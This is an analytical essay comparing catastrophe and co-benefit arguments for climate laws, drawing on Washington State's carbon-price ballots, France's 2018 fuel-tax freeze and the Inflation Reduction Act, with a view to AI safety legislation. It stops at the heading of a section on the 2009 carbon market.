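# Catastrophe Arguments and Co-benefit Arguments in Climate Legislation, and What They Suggest for AI Safety Law

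## What is the difference between a catastrophe argument and a co-benefit argument for a law?

Advocates argue for climate laws in two broad ways. A catastrophe argument is that a country should act now because a very bad outcome, even an unlikely one, would be ruinous or impossible to undo. A co-benefit argument is that the law would also bring other benefits, such as factory jobs, cleaner air or lower energy bills. People who want safety laws for artificial intelligence face the same choice, since many of them also fear a catastrophe. Some of the climate record seems to favor leaving catastrophe out of the argument. Washington State's voters twice rejected carbon taxes, and France froze a fuel-tax rise in 2018 after mass protests. In 2022 the United States Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, which its backers presented as a law about jobs, manufacturing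 and lower costs.

But those measures also worked differently. The defeated ones charged people for emitting carbon dioxide, while the American law paid people and companies to build and buy clean equipment. So we should distinguish the framing (the reason advocates stress) from the instrument (the legal tool, such as a tax, tradable permit, subsidy or ban).

### What a carbon price does

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, which a government can set through a tax or a permit market. With a carbon tax, the government fixes the charge and lets emitters decide how much to emit. With a permit market, also called emissions trading, it fixes total emissions, hands out or auctions permits for that amount, and lets firms trade them, so the market sets the price. Under either system, a power company cuts a tonne of emissions if doing so costs less than the tax or the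 permit, and otherwise it pays. Households mostly pay the carbon price indirectly, through petrol, heating and electricity, and some respond by driving less or choosing a different boiler when they next replace theirs.

Economists like a charge on emissions because the cheapest cuts get made first. Suppose two factories each emit 200 tonnes, and the government wants to cut the total by 200 tonnes. The first factory can cut for $20 a tonne and the second for $80. A rule that makes each factory cut 100 tonnes costs them $10,000 in total. Under a charge of $60 a tonne, the first factory cuts all its emissions for $4,000, and the second cuts nothing and pays the charge. Emissions fall by the same amount for less than half the cost, and the government doesn't need to know which factory can cut more cheaply. But the second factory pays the government $12,000, when the rule would have cost it $8,000.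 Economists treat that payment as a transfer rather than a cost to society, because the government can give the money back or spend it, but it is still a cost to the factory and its customers.

Support for carbon pricing among economists is unusually broad. The 2019 *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*, whose first signatories included 28 Nobel laureates and four former heads of the US Federal Reserve, called a carbon tax the most cost-effective way to cut emissions at the scale and speed required. Aldy and Stavins (2011), in *Using the Market to Address Climate Change*, went further and called carbon pricing the only approach that would be both feasible and cost-effective on a meaningful scale. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, in *Leading economists offer 5 carbon tax recommendations*, accepted the cost argument as basic economics but added that the strength of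 the price signal depends on the details of the tax.

Carbon pricing is more politically viable than its famous defeats suggest. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 such policies now cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, and they raised more than $107 billion in 2025. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reported that permit markets bring in more than 70% of the revenue, and that carbon tax revenue fell by a fifth in 2025, largely because Canada had abolished its federal fuel charge that April.

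### What a subsidy does

A subsidy makes the clean option cheaper but leaves the price of the dirty one unchanged. A grant for an electric car gives a family a reason to buy one, but no reason to drive its petrol car less in the meantime. Taxpayers cover the cost, or future taxpayers do if the government borrows, so nobody receives a separate bill for carbon.

Some of the money also goes to people who would have bought the car anyway. In climate policy terms, any emissions cuts from those purchases lack "additionality". The glossary in *Annex I* (2022) by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a cut in emissions as additional only if it would not have happened without the policy.

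Economists call it industrial policy when a government uses subsidies to build up chosen industries. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define it more broadly as policy that explicitly targets the structure of economic activity to pursue a public goal. Subsidies are its most obvious form, but import protection, worker training and exemptions from regulation also count. They name the Inflation Reduction Act as a recent American example. The economic case rests on gains that a private firm creates but cannot collect, such as know-how that spreads to its rivals, and on projects that pay only if several firms invest at once. The usual practical objections are that officials may not know which industries deserve help and that companies may lobby for support they don't deserve. Juhász and colleagues think the real test is whether a government can stop supporting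 companies that fail, and they note that the US Department of Energy gave loan guarantees both to Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that failed, and to Tesla.

### The fat-tail argument

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) gives the most developed version of the catastrophe argument in climate economics. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. This works well when the probability of extreme losses falls very fast, as in a bell curve. The distribution then has a thin tail, and an analyst can ignore the far end without much error. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly than exponentially, and the far end may matter a great deal. Suppose each doubling of the loss only halves its probability. Each doubling then adds as much to the total as the one before,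 so the total keeps growing without limit and the result depends on where the analyst stops counting.

Weitzman argues that climate risk has a fat tail because nobody has data on extremes. We can estimate the odds of ordinary outcomes fairly well from observation, but not the odds of events far outside experience, and that uncertainty fattens the tail. He averaged 22 published studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and got about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for the extra greenhouse gases that thawing soils could release, he used 5% for more than 10°C and 1% for more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they rest on science from before 2008.

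He then combined the fat tail with a standard assumption, that a little extra consumption is worth more the less people have. The result, which he named the dismal theorem, is that the expected value of protecting consumption has no upper limit unless the analyst puts a finite price on the end of civilisation. That value then depends almost entirely on the price chosen. In one of his examples, with a very high price, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a one-in-200 chance of a life-ending catastrophe.

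Weitzman did not recommend paying that. He compared strong action on emissions to fire insurance, which a homeowner buys without expecting a fire, and argued that this insurance motive can matter more than how much to discount the distant future, which economists have long disputed. He admitted that the theorem does not determine how much insurance to buy. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that its conditions are limited and do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations, though he granted that the choice of distribution matters. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the argument than to its technicalities. That emphasis seems right, because the insurance reasoning depends on a small but persistent chance of enormous loss and can hold even if the expected loss is finite.

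The same reasoning could apply to other dangers, and Weitzman listed several, including asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems". In 2009 he judged climate change the most worrying of these, but conceded that his judgment perhaps rested on little more than intuition.

A catastrophe argument supports large-scale action soon, but not any particular policy. A tax, a ban or a very large subsidy could all serve. Weitzman used the argument to urge research into geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet) as an emergency measure.

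### One policy, two reasons

The IPCC glossary defines a co-benefit as a positive effect that a policy aimed at one objective has on another. Which effect counts as the co-benefit therefore depends on what the policy is for, and people can disagree about that. Juhász and colleagues define industrial policy so that its goals can include both good jobs and the climate transition. A senator from a manufacturing state could sincerely regard a battery-factory subsidy as a jobs law whose co-benefit is lower emissions.

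Suppose a law would have the government pay half the cost of replacing gas boilers. A catastrophe argument for it is that further warming carries a small chance of an irreversible disaster. A co-benefit argument for the same law is that local fitters will get work and families will breathe cleaner air. If the law taxed heating gas instead, the catastrophe argument would apply just as well, and so would the clean air argument. The argument about work for fitters would be weaker, because a tax doesn't directly create jobs for them. Some co-benefits fit certain policy instruments more naturally, which is one reason the argument and the instrument tend to change together in real campaigns.

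A second reason may be that a carbon price draws political debate onto consumer costs, while rules such as renewable-energy quotas avoid this. Raymond (2023) described this as a widely held belief but doubted it, since opponents have used cost arguments against environmental regulation for decades. But in *Framing market-based versus regulatory climate policies*, Young, Gurganus and Raymond (2022) found that no study had compared how politicians talk about the two kinds of policy.

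### The two-by-two table

Crossing the two framings with the two kinds of instrument gives four boxes.

| | Charge on emissions | Subsidy or other industrial policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe or climate-damage framing** | Washington's two rejected carbon taxes; France's frozen fuel-tax rise | No famous law; the nearest thing is Weitzman's plea for geoengineering research |
| **Co-benefit framing** | Washington's carbon market, which voters kept in 2024 | The Inflation Reduction Act |

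These placings are provisional. Campaigners mix their arguments, and many climate campaigns talk about floods and droughts without warning of ruin, so the top row covers more than the catastrophe argument proper. The columns also overlap. Washington's market, a cap-and-invest scheme, auctions permits and spends the revenue on public programmes, so it both charges and subsidises.

The popular comparison is between the top left box, a tax defended with catastrophe arguments, and the bottom right box, a subsidy defended with co-benefits. Both the message and the policy differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the message. Let *f* be the support a measure gains when its advocates switch to co-benefits, *i* the support it gains when a subsidy replaces a charge, and *h* any extra gain when both happen together. The gap in support between a failed tax and a passed subsidy is then *f*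 + *i* + *h*. If the gap is 20 points, the change of message might account for all of it or none of it, or might even have reduced support by five points while the subsidy added 25. The settings also differed, since the cases include a ballot in one American state, street protest in France and a vote in Congress.

### What could tell them apart

*How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026) varied only the framing of three proposals: more renewable energy, better energy efficiency and a minimum energy tax. It showed them to 12,325 people in six European countries after an introduction about either climate damage or energy security. Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.76 with the climate introduction and 4.79 with the security one, a difference well within chance. But the climate introduction raised support among people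 who put climate first and lowered it among those more worried about the economy or immigration. The result bears only partly on catastrophe arguments, since the climate introduction mentioned floods, droughts and food prices but not irreversible ruin. The average also combines support for a tax with support for two more popular kinds of measure.

Funke, Konc and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the effect of the instrument, in *Prices vs. Quantities from a Citizen's Perspective*. They described carbon pricing to 13,665 people in seven European countries, to some as a tax and to others as an economically equivalent emissions trading system. Opposition was eight percentage points lower for trading, though most of that difference went to neutral answers rather than support. Respondents expected the tax to raise living costs more, and that belief explained around 30% of the difference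 in opposition. It's debatable whether the experiment varied the instrument or its name. If people fear one of two equally costly designs more, part of the apparent instrument effect comes from presentation. The experiment also compared one charge with another, so it can't show how much support a subsidy would gain.

A crossed experiment would do better. Some people would read about a tax and others about a subsidy, and each group would be split again between a warning of catastrophe and a promise of co-benefits. This would fill all four boxes and give *f*, *i* and *h* separately. In *The Electoral Effects of Green Industrial Policies*, Fesenfeld and Maissen (2026) registered a similar design that assigns the kind of green investment and the framing independently, but both of their policies are investments, so the charge column stays empty. Park (2024) planned a test closer to the Inflation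 Reduction Act, which gives either a jobs or a security argument for an electric-car subsidy that favours American-made vehicles.

Surveys measure what people think of a proposal they read on a screen, but a law also has to get past legislators, lobbies and a paid opposition campaign. The useful evidence on that part of the question comes from historical cases in which advocates changed their argument for a bill while its text stayed the same, or kept their argument while the bill changed from a charge to a subsidy. Such cases are rare, and each is affected by its own circumstances of timing and party. But if legislators rejected a bill presented as climate policy and then voted for the same text as a jobs bill, it would be hard to explain the change by who had to pay under the bill.

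## Why did Washington State reject carbon taxes twice and then keep a carbon market?

Washington's voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and again in 2018. In 2024 a majority voted No for a third time, but this time the measure would have repealed a carbon market that the state legislature had created in 2021, so the market stayed.

| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) | Initiative 2117 (2024) |
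|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Yes vote | Tax carbon and cut other taxes | Charge a carbon fee and spend it on green projects | Repeal the carbon market |
| Price per tonne | $15, then $25, rising to $100 | $15, rising by $2 a year | About $22 to $56 in 2023 |
| Campaign money, pro-carbon-price side | $3.2 million | $16.4 million | $5 million by late May |
| Campaign money, other side | $1.4 million | $31.6 million | $8.5 million by late May |
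| Yes / No | 40.75% / 59.25% | 43.44% / 56.56% | 38.05% / 61.95% |

### A carbon tax paired with tax cuts

Carbon Washington, a small grassroots group led by the economist Yoram Bauman, designed the carbon tax in Initiative 732 to appeal to moderates and conservatives as well as liberals. The tax would have started at $15 a tonne in July 2017, increased to $25 a year later, and then risen by 3.5% plus inflation each year to a maximum of $100. The state would have given the money back by cutting its sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, nearly abolishing a tax on manufacturers, and sending refunds to low-paid workers.

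This design split the climate movement. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) gives the fullest account. The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of environmental, labour and social justice groups, wanted to spend carbon revenue on green jobs and poorer communities, and believed that such a plan polled better. It tried and failed to reach a compromise with Carbon Washington. Most of its members then opposed the tax or, like the Sierra Club, declined to back it.

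The president of the state labour council and leaders of social justice groups made the case against the carbon tax in the state voters' pamphlet, the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiative Measure No. 732* (2016). They argued that it would take $797 million from public services over six years and do nothing for jobs or polluted neighbourhoods. The $797 million was the state's estimate, and it implied that the tax cuts would exceed the new revenue by about a tenth. Carbon Washington's forecast showed a small gain. Some industrial companies also opposed the tax, with Kaiser Aluminum as the largest donor. But the Yes campaign spent more than twice as much as the No campaign and still lost by over 18 points.

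Supporters made little use of catastrophe arguments. Their statement in the pamphlet began with dirty air and water, then turned to asthma, local jobs and savings of hundreds of dollars a year for the average family. In their rebuttal, they called climate damage their "main argument" and wrote that droughts, fires and floods "will definitely threaten" the environment and the economy. But they regarded this harm as certain, whereas Weitzman's argument rests on a small chance of catastrophe.

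### A carbon fee that paid for green projects

The Alliance then wrote its own measure, Initiative 1631, which would have charged $15 a tonne from 2020. The charge would have risen by $2 a year plus inflation until the state had met its 2035 emissions goal and was on course to meet its 2050 goal. After administrative costs, 70% of the money would have gone to clean air and energy, 25% to water and forests, and 5% to preparing communities for climate change. The plan included at least $50 million for workers harmed by the decline of fossil fuels.

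The measure called its charge a "fee", and its ballot title said that it "concerns pollution", while the 2016 title said "concerns taxes". In the Washington Secretary of State's pamphlet, *Initiative Measure No. 1631* (2018), supporters wrote about children's health, clean air and water, 41,000 new jobs, and making oil companies pay for their pollution. They never used the word "climate", though the ballot title and the text of the measure did. Elsewhere, supporters stressed urgency. Fawn Sharp, president of the Quinault Indian Nation, argued in Crosscut's *Arguments for and against I-1631's carbon fees* (2018) that "our communities can't wait". That statement expresses impatience about pollution but doesn't warn of irreversible disaster.

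Oil companies paid for most of the opposition, led by BP with $13.15 million and Phillips 66 with $7.2 million. Among supporters, the Nature Conservancy gave $3.4 million, and Bill Gates and Michael Bloomberg gave $1 million each. In their statement, opponents called the fee a $2.3 billion energy tax that would raise the price of gasoline by up to 14 cents a gallon at first and by more every year. They also objected that six of the state's ten largest emitters would be exempt and that an unelected board would spend the money. Cliff Mass, an atmospheric scientist who signed the rebuttal against the 2018 fee, evidently did not object to carbon taxes as such, since he had signed the statement for the 2016 tax.

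Initiative 1631 tested co-benefit arguments about as fully as a carbon price is likely to, and it lost by 13 points. Both Washington taxes were provisionally placed under climate-damage framing, but 1631 belongs with the co-benefit cases, and the label is only partly right for 732. Neither campaign relied on a catastrophe argument, so neither can show how one affects a carbon tax's chances.

The fee got 2.7 points more than the tax had, but that difference is a poor measure of how much the green spending helped, because the 2018 vote was in a midterm year and the fee's opponents outspent its supporters by nearly two to one. The co-benefits may have added more than 2.7 points, with oil money offsetting part of the gain.

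### Ideology and cost in the two defeats

Anderson and colleagues examined both votes in 6,038 precincts, the smallest areas for which the state reports results. To measure each precinct's ideology without relying on party, they used its votes on twelve other ballot measures, on subjects such as gun control, the minimum wage and grocery taxes. They then used a standard statistical method to place every precinct on a scale from most liberal to most conservative.

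That scale accounted for 91% of the variation in support for the carbon taxes, slightly more than the precinct's vote for president did. Support was 81 points lower at the conservative end than at the liberal end. Liberal precincts preferred the 2018 fee and conservative ones preferred the 2016 tax, as the designers of each had intended. In the most liberal tenth of the state, support rose by 12.5 points between the two votes. But even if support had risen that much in every left-leaning precinct, the fee would have received only 47.6% of the vote.

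Ideology explains why support for the taxes varied between precincts, but not why average support was below half. If support had been ten points higher in every precinct, ideology would have explained exactly as much of the variation, but the 2018 fee would have passed.

The study suggests that the average voter opposed the taxes because of their cost. It estimated each precinct's likely bill from how many people commuted by car and how large their homes were, with an average of $266 per person per year. It then measured how much support fell as the bill rose, holding ideology, income and other characteristics constant, and used that relationship to express votes in dollars. By this measure, voters in the average precinct placed no positive value on the 2016 tax cuts, and valued everything in the 2018 package other than the energy bill at less than $20 per person per year. Voters seem to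 have believed the taxes would cost them money but discounted the benefits, whether a lower sales tax or clean energy.

I would put more weight on the direction of that result than on the dollar figures.

The findings on energy costs assume that nothing else about car commuters and people in large homes made them vote No. The ideology finding is also limited. Two of the twelve measures concerned a clean-car subsidy and an oil tax, so the scale partly reflects attitudes to the environment. Precinct averages also smooth out differences between individuals. In the researchers' survey of individuals, ideology alone explained only 28% of the variation in support. In the journal version, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) describe expected energy costs as only part of the reason average voters were opposed.

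The same survey suggests that the campaigns themselves greatly reduced support for the fee. On the day of the 2018 election and the day before, the researchers described the fee to people across the United States. After weighting to match the electorate, 67% said they would vote for it. Support among Washington residents was about 20 points lower than among people elsewhere with similar politics and backgrounds. No comparable gap appeared on eleven other environmental questions, so Washingtonians weren't simply less environmentally minded. But the survey used paid online volunteers, and it overestimated support for the fee even in Washington. It also can't separate the effect of opposition advertising from that of new information, or from the caution people feel when a vote is real.

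### The repeal vote of 2024

The 2021 Climate Commitment Act set up a cap-and-invest market that opened in 2023, in which the state sells fewer permits each year. The proceeds go mainly to cleaner transport, helping communities and ecosystems withstand climate change, and reducing health gaps linked to pollution. The auctions raised about $1.8 billion in 2023.

Let's Go Washington, a political committee founded by the hedge-fund manager Brian Heywood, collected the signatures for repeal. Its slogan was "Stop The Hidden Gas Tax", according to the Washington Policy Center's *Citizens Guide to Initiative 2117 to Repeal the Climate Commitment Act* (2024). Guides.vote's *Washington Initiative 2117* (2024) listed cost as the main argument for repeal. It reported that permits had sold for between $22.20 and $56.01 a tonne in 2023 and that fuel companies had passed on about 26 cents a gallon.

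The market's defenders included Microsoft, Amazon and BP, which was the largest donor against the 2018 fee. They again relied on co-benefits. Statements collected in BallotReady's *Initiative Measure Number 2117* warned that repeal would harm rivers and salmon, and argued that getting off fossil fuels was the real way to lower transport costs.

The argument and the kind of policy changed little between 2018 and 2024. The fee that voters rejected in 2018 and the market they kept in 2024 both charged for carbon and spent the money on green projects, and defenders of both talked about local benefits. The market was not cheaper either, because the fee would have reached $21 a tonne by 2023, before inflation, which is near the bottom of the range of permit prices.

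### Why the result changed

The simplest explanation is that a No vote kept things as they were. Some voters reject any initiative they are unsure about, and their No votes counted against a carbon price in 2018 and for one in 2024. If everyone else voted on carbon pricing itself and split the same way both times, these cautious voters would account for the difference between the 43.44% who voted Yes in 2018 and the 61.95% who voted No in 2024. They would make up about 18.5% of voters, and 53% of the rest would favour a carbon price. Both outcomes could therefore have happened without anyone changing their mind.

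Nobody has measured that group, which would have to be 18.5% for caution to explain everything. But two polls from October 2024 are consistent with the idea. They put repeal at 30% and 31%, with more than a fifth of voters undecided. Repeal finished at 38%, so roughly two-thirds of the undecided seem to have voted No.

A change in who voted is a weaker explanation. About 690,000 more people voted on the repeal than on the 2018 fee, but King County, which contains Seattle and strongly favours carbon pricing, cast a smaller share of the total (29%, down from 31%). The pro-carbon-price side also gained 12 to 24 points in every one of the 39 counties, and its five best counties ranked in the same order both times. If a few liberal areas had grown or turned out more heavily, the gains would have been concentrated there. We would expect such a broad shift if many kinds of voters lean towards No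 when unsure, though a statewide change of opinion would look much the same.

People who already benefited from the market probably also helped keep it. By 2024 it was funding projects, and a law can create its own defenders this way, which political scientists call policy feedback. Voters also saw what they would lose. The short title in the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiative 2117 Explanatory Statement* (2024) mentioned only a ban on carbon trading and the repeal of the law, but TVW's *2024 Video Voters' Guide* added that repeal would reduce funding for transportation, clean air, renewable energy and conservation. Supporters of the 2016 and 2018 proposals could only promise benefits, and voters had discounted those promises.

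But the projects alone didn't make the law safe from repeal. In an Elway poll of 403 registered voters in May 2024, more than a year after the market opened, 41% supported repeal, 31% opposed it and 28% were undecided, with a margin of error of five points. By early September, Elway found only 30% in favour and 46% against. The law and its projects existed in both months, so something else moved opinion over the summer, most likely the campaign or voters learning more about what repeal would cut. However, an April poll for Defend Washington, a group opposed to repeal, had found 37% in favour and 57% against, very close to the final result. Differences in question wording may explain some of these swings.

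A less convincing explanation is that voters kept the market because they couldn't see its price. Funke and colleagues found somewhat less opposition to permits than to an equivalent tax. But in Washington, the repeal campaign spent months telling drivers that the market was a gas tax, and the ballot title called it "carbon tax credit trading". The 2018 campaign had also avoided the word "tax", but its opponents used it anyway.

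The market also had an advantage over both taxes because it never needed a majority of voters to vote Yes. After the 2018 defeat, Anderson and colleagues suggested that a carbon price might have a better chance in a legislature than on the ballot, and Washington's legislature passed the market in 2021. The two earlier votes suggest that the same plan would probably have lost if the legislature had put it to voters that year.

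## Why did France freeze its carbon tax in 2018?

At the end of 2018, the French government cancelled a planned rise in its carbon tax after weeks of mass protest over the cost of fuel. Unlike the taxes that Washington's voters rejected, which had never taken effect, the French tax had been in place since 2014. It had grown more than sixfold without provoking protests on that scale, so we need to explain why people turned against it when they did.

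### From €7 a tonne to €44.60

The tax was a carbon component within French duties on petrol, diesel, heating oil and gas. It started at €7 a tonne of carbon dioxide and reached €44.60 in 2018. *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) reports that President Emmanuel Macron's government had sped up the scheduled increases. The rate was due to reach €86.20 by 2022.

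Oil was getting more expensive at the same time. Between October 2017 and October 2018, the pump price of petrol rose by 15% and that of diesel by 23%. For diesel, that was a rise of roughly 28 cents, to about €1.50 a litre. Higher fuel taxes had added 7.6 cents in 2018, so the oil market caused most of the increase, but the government could cancel only the tax.

Priscillia Ludosky, a businesswoman from near Paris, started an online petition about fuel prices in May 2018. It had 300,000 signatures by mid-October and close to a million a month later. On 17 November, protesters blocked roads and roundabouts across the country, wearing the yellow high-visibility vests that French law requires drivers to carry. The Interior Ministry counted almost 288,000 people at the movement's peak, and 75% of respondents in one poll supported it. The government offered a six-month pause in fuel-tax rises,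 then cancelled the 2019 increase and abandoned the later increases it had planned.

### What the 2019 increase would have cost

The planned rise from €44.60 to €86.20 a tonne meant four yearly increases of about €10.40. Burning a litre of diesel emits about 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide, so each increase would have added 2.8 cents to the price of a litre before value-added tax.

The government was also raising the duty on diesel to match the duty on petrol, which France had long taxed more heavily. The economist Thomas Douenne attributed 2.6 cents a litre of the increases up to 2018 to this change. If we assume another 2.6 cents for 2019 and add value-added tax, which France also charges on fuel duty, we get the increases the government had planned for January 2019.

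| Cents per litre | Diesel | Petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax step | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Diesel alignment | 2.6 | none |
| Value-added tax at 20% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 2.9 |

Someone who drove 15,000 km a year in a diesel car using six litres per 100 km would have paid about €59 more in 2019. A rural commuter driving twice as far would have paid €117 more. By 2022, the four carbon tax increases together would have added about 13.5 cents a litre, or roughly €120 a year for the first driver and €240 for the second, if neither used less fuel.

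Only about half of the 2019 increase on diesel came from the carbon price. The rest was meant to align diesel tax with petrol tax. The government could have halved the rise for diesel drivers by postponing that alignment, and kept its carbon schedule intact.

### Who paid, and where the money went

People in the countryside and on the edges of cities often had no alternative to driving. Many had bought diesel cars while the state was keeping diesel cheap. In July 2018, the government had cut the speed limit on country roads from 90 to 80 km/h, which some rural drivers saw as another sign that politicians in Paris didn't understand how they lived.

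The tax also took a larger share of income from poorer households. Douenne estimated that the increases in fossil-fuel taxes between 2016 and 2018 took 2.6 times as large a share of income from the poorest tenth of households as from the richest tenth. Hauliers and some other businesses were fully or partly exempt from fuel duty, while ordinary drivers paid the full rate.

Meanwhile, Macron's government had repealed the wealth tax and cut other taxes on capital and labour. Economists call it a "double dividend" when a government taxes pollution and cuts taxes that discourage work or investment. But Douenne notes that the gains went mainly to people with high incomes, especially those at the very top. Most of the growing carbon revenue went into the general budget instead of back to households, so protesters could plausibly say that drivers were paying for tax cuts for the rich. Macron rejected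 this, saying the fuel tax was meant to discourage the use of fossil fuels. A tax can reduce emissions and also help pay for a tax cut, so both descriptions can be true.

These complaints were about fairness, and people could make them while fully accepting climate science. One statement from the movement called for a "real ecological policy", including taxes on fuel for ships and aircraft. The movement's wider list of 42 demands dealt mostly with democracy, social justice and tax justice.

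### A tax that gave the money back

Economists usually recommend returning the revenue in equal payments to everyone. Richer households spend more on fuel in absolute terms, so most poorer households would get back more than they paid. In February and March 2019, during the protests, Douenne and Fabre asked a representative sample of 3,002 French people about such a plan. The plan would have raised the carbon tax by €50 a tonne, slightly more than the €41.60 the government had planned to add by 2022, and paid every adult €110 a year.

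Only 10% approved of the plan, and 70% disapproved.

Using official surveys of household spending, Douenne and Fabre estimated that 70% of households would gain from the policy. Only 14% of respondents expected to gain, while 22% thought it would make no difference to their finances. The average household would have gained €24 a year per "consumption unit", a measure that adjusts for household size, but respondents expected to lose €89 on average. An assumption that people wouldn't cut their fuel use doesn't fully explain this pessimism, because 77% would still have been too pessimistic about their own finances even if nobody had cut back.

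About 60% of respondents also said the plan would not benefit the poorest households, and 66% said it would not be effective in reducing pollution and fighting climate change. The second doubt is more reasonable. The researchers estimated that the tax would have cut French emissions by about 0.8% a year, so people may have meant that the effect was too small to matter.

The researchers then tried to correct the mistakes about money. They used each person's answers about driving, heating and home size to predict whether the household would gain or lose. They gave the result to about two-thirds of the sample and said that such predictions were right five times out of six. Among people who had expected to lose but were predicted to gain, only 12% came to believe that they would gain. People accepted bad news much more readily: 82% of those who had expected to gain accepted that they would probably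 lose, although this group was small and the true figure could be as low as 65%.

Information about fairness did no better. Telling people that the plan would help the poorest households and cost the richest had no overall effect on whether they believed this. People who were badly wrong about their own gains became 13 percentage points more likely to think that the plan would hurt the poor.

In the 2020 version of the study, Douenne and Fabre attributed much of this to motivated reasoning, meaning that people who already disliked the tax found reasons to dismiss good news about it. Respondents who approved of the plan were better at correcting their mistakes, and yellow vest supporters were worse. In the published article, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), they wrote more cautiously that the pattern is consistent with distrust, uncertainty or motivated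 reasoning.

Distrust seems to me at least as good an explanation. The survey described the plan as one "the government" was studying, months after that government had kept most of the revenue from the existing tax. Almost every household would lose money without the €110 payment, so a respondent who doubted that it would keep arriving was right to expect a loss.

### Would a fairer tax have survived?

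Believing that one won't lose money appears to increase support. Douenne and Fabre tested this with versions of the plan that paid only people below a certain income. They varied the cut-off at random, so that some people with similar incomes qualified and others didn't. They estimated that becoming convinced one won't lose money raises acceptance, meaning any answer other than No, by about 50 percentage points. They also estimated that approval could reach 90% if everyone held correct beliefs about their own finances, the effect on the poor and the effect on emissions.

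I wouldn't rely on the 90% figure, because it extrapolates to what might happen if people changed their minds, and the experiment's main finding is that they rarely do. Offering money had a much smaller direct effect. In the version that paid €550 a year to the poorest fifth, Douenne and Fabre found 43% acceptance among people who qualified and 36% among those who didn't.

Equal payments would also have left some households worse off. Douenne calculated that even if the government had returned all the revenue from the 2016 to 2018 increases equally, a quarter of the poorest tenth of households would have lost more than €32 a year, while the typical household in the richest tenth would have lost €28. How much a household loses depends largely on where it is and how it heats its home, and it is hard for a government to identify those who lose most.

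France's Council of Economic Analysis, which advises the prime minister, proposed larger payments to poorer households and none to the richest. According to BSI Economics' *French opinions on climate policies (Policy Brief)*, the poorest tenth could typically expect to gain €200 a year, and only 14% of the poorer half would lose money. In theory, this design largely answers the complaint that the tax was unfair. It might have worked better as part of the original tax than as a later fix from a government many people no longer trusted.

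### Would another argument have helped?

The official case for the tax was about climate. Its name, the "climate-energy contribution", avoided the word "tax", as Washington's 2018 "fee" did. France therefore belongs in the climate-damage row of the two-by-two table, but the episode is weak evidence about catastrophe arguments because discouraging fossil fuels is a more modest aim than preventing an irreversible disaster.

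The climate argument is also an unlikely cause of the failure, because the tax had kept the same name and purpose through several years of increases. By late 2018, fuel was much more expensive, the tax was higher, and the government had recently cut taxes for the wealthy. Those changes seem enough to explain the timing.

Douenne and Fabre's survey came close to testing two framings. Before any policy questions, some respondents read about rising temperatures and the damage from climate change. Others read that fine-particle pollution kills 48,000 people a year in France, which is the basis of a co-benefit argument for burning less fuel. The rest read both texts or neither. The climate information slightly increased belief that the tax plan would work, and the pollution information had no detectable effect. But neither text mentioned a tax, and the result concerns belief in the plan's effectiveness,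 not support for it.

People objected to the tax itself and to what the government did with the money, so the government could have answered them more directly by changing the policy than by campaigning about cleaner air. Such a campaign might have won over a few people, but it would not have changed the 6.5 cents, given rural drivers a bus service or moved the revenue out of the general budget. In the same survey, people preferred subsidies and regulations to taxes and strongly supported public investment. They also liked measures with co-benefits such as cleaner air, but liking such measures is different from accepting a tax because it would make the air cleaner.

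The 70% disapproval was not permanent. Douenne and Fabre cite surveys from before and after the protests in which about half the population accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax. Their own survey took place when opinion was unusually unfavorable, and it asked about a specific plan with specific effects on fuel prices, which probably also made people warier.

### Protests without a new carbon-tax rise

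The freeze at €44.60 outlasted the protests. The European Union has planned its own carbon market for road fuel and heating but has delayed the start.

In September 2026, *Vers un retour des "Gilets jaunes" ?* (Djabari, 2026) reported that calls for the yellow vests to protest again on 17 October were spreading on social media because of soaring pump prices and worries about purchasing power. These calls came even though France had not raised its carbon tax again.

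By then, high school students had been blockading schools for more than three weeks over poor conditions, and the two movements joined up. The CGT, one of the main trade unions, backed the protests and demanded higher wages and pensions, lower prices and better protection of public services (Associated Press, *Protesters across France rally over rising living costs, joining students' grievances*, 2026). Farmers and climate activists also took part. Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez put turnout at about 550,000 (Xinhua, *Around 550,000 people take part in protests across France, about 400 arrested*, 2026), nearly twice the ministry's peak count for 2018. *France's October 17 protests* (Henshell, 2026) puts it at up to 800,000. A week later, on 24 October, the minister counted 410,000 protesters and the unions counted 800,000 (Linternaute, *Manifestations du 24 octobre*, 2026).

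The comparison with 2018 is rough, because the students had grievances of their own and probably account for much of the larger turnout. Still, fuel prices helped bring hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets without a new carbon-tax rise, which makes it less likely that the 2018 protests were mainly a rejection of climate policy. A government that schedules carbon-tax increases years ahead can't know what oil will cost when each one takes effect. France's schedule had no provision strong enough to protect households when the tax and oil prices rose together.

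## How did the Inflation Reduction Act pass after carbon pricing had failed in Congress?

Congress has twice come close to a broad national carbon price. The House passed a bill to create a market for emissions permits in 2009, and Senate Democrats considered a carbon fee in 2021, but neither became law. The Inflation Reduction Act, which passed in August 2022 with no Republican votes, relied mainly on tax credits.

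### The 2009 carbon market

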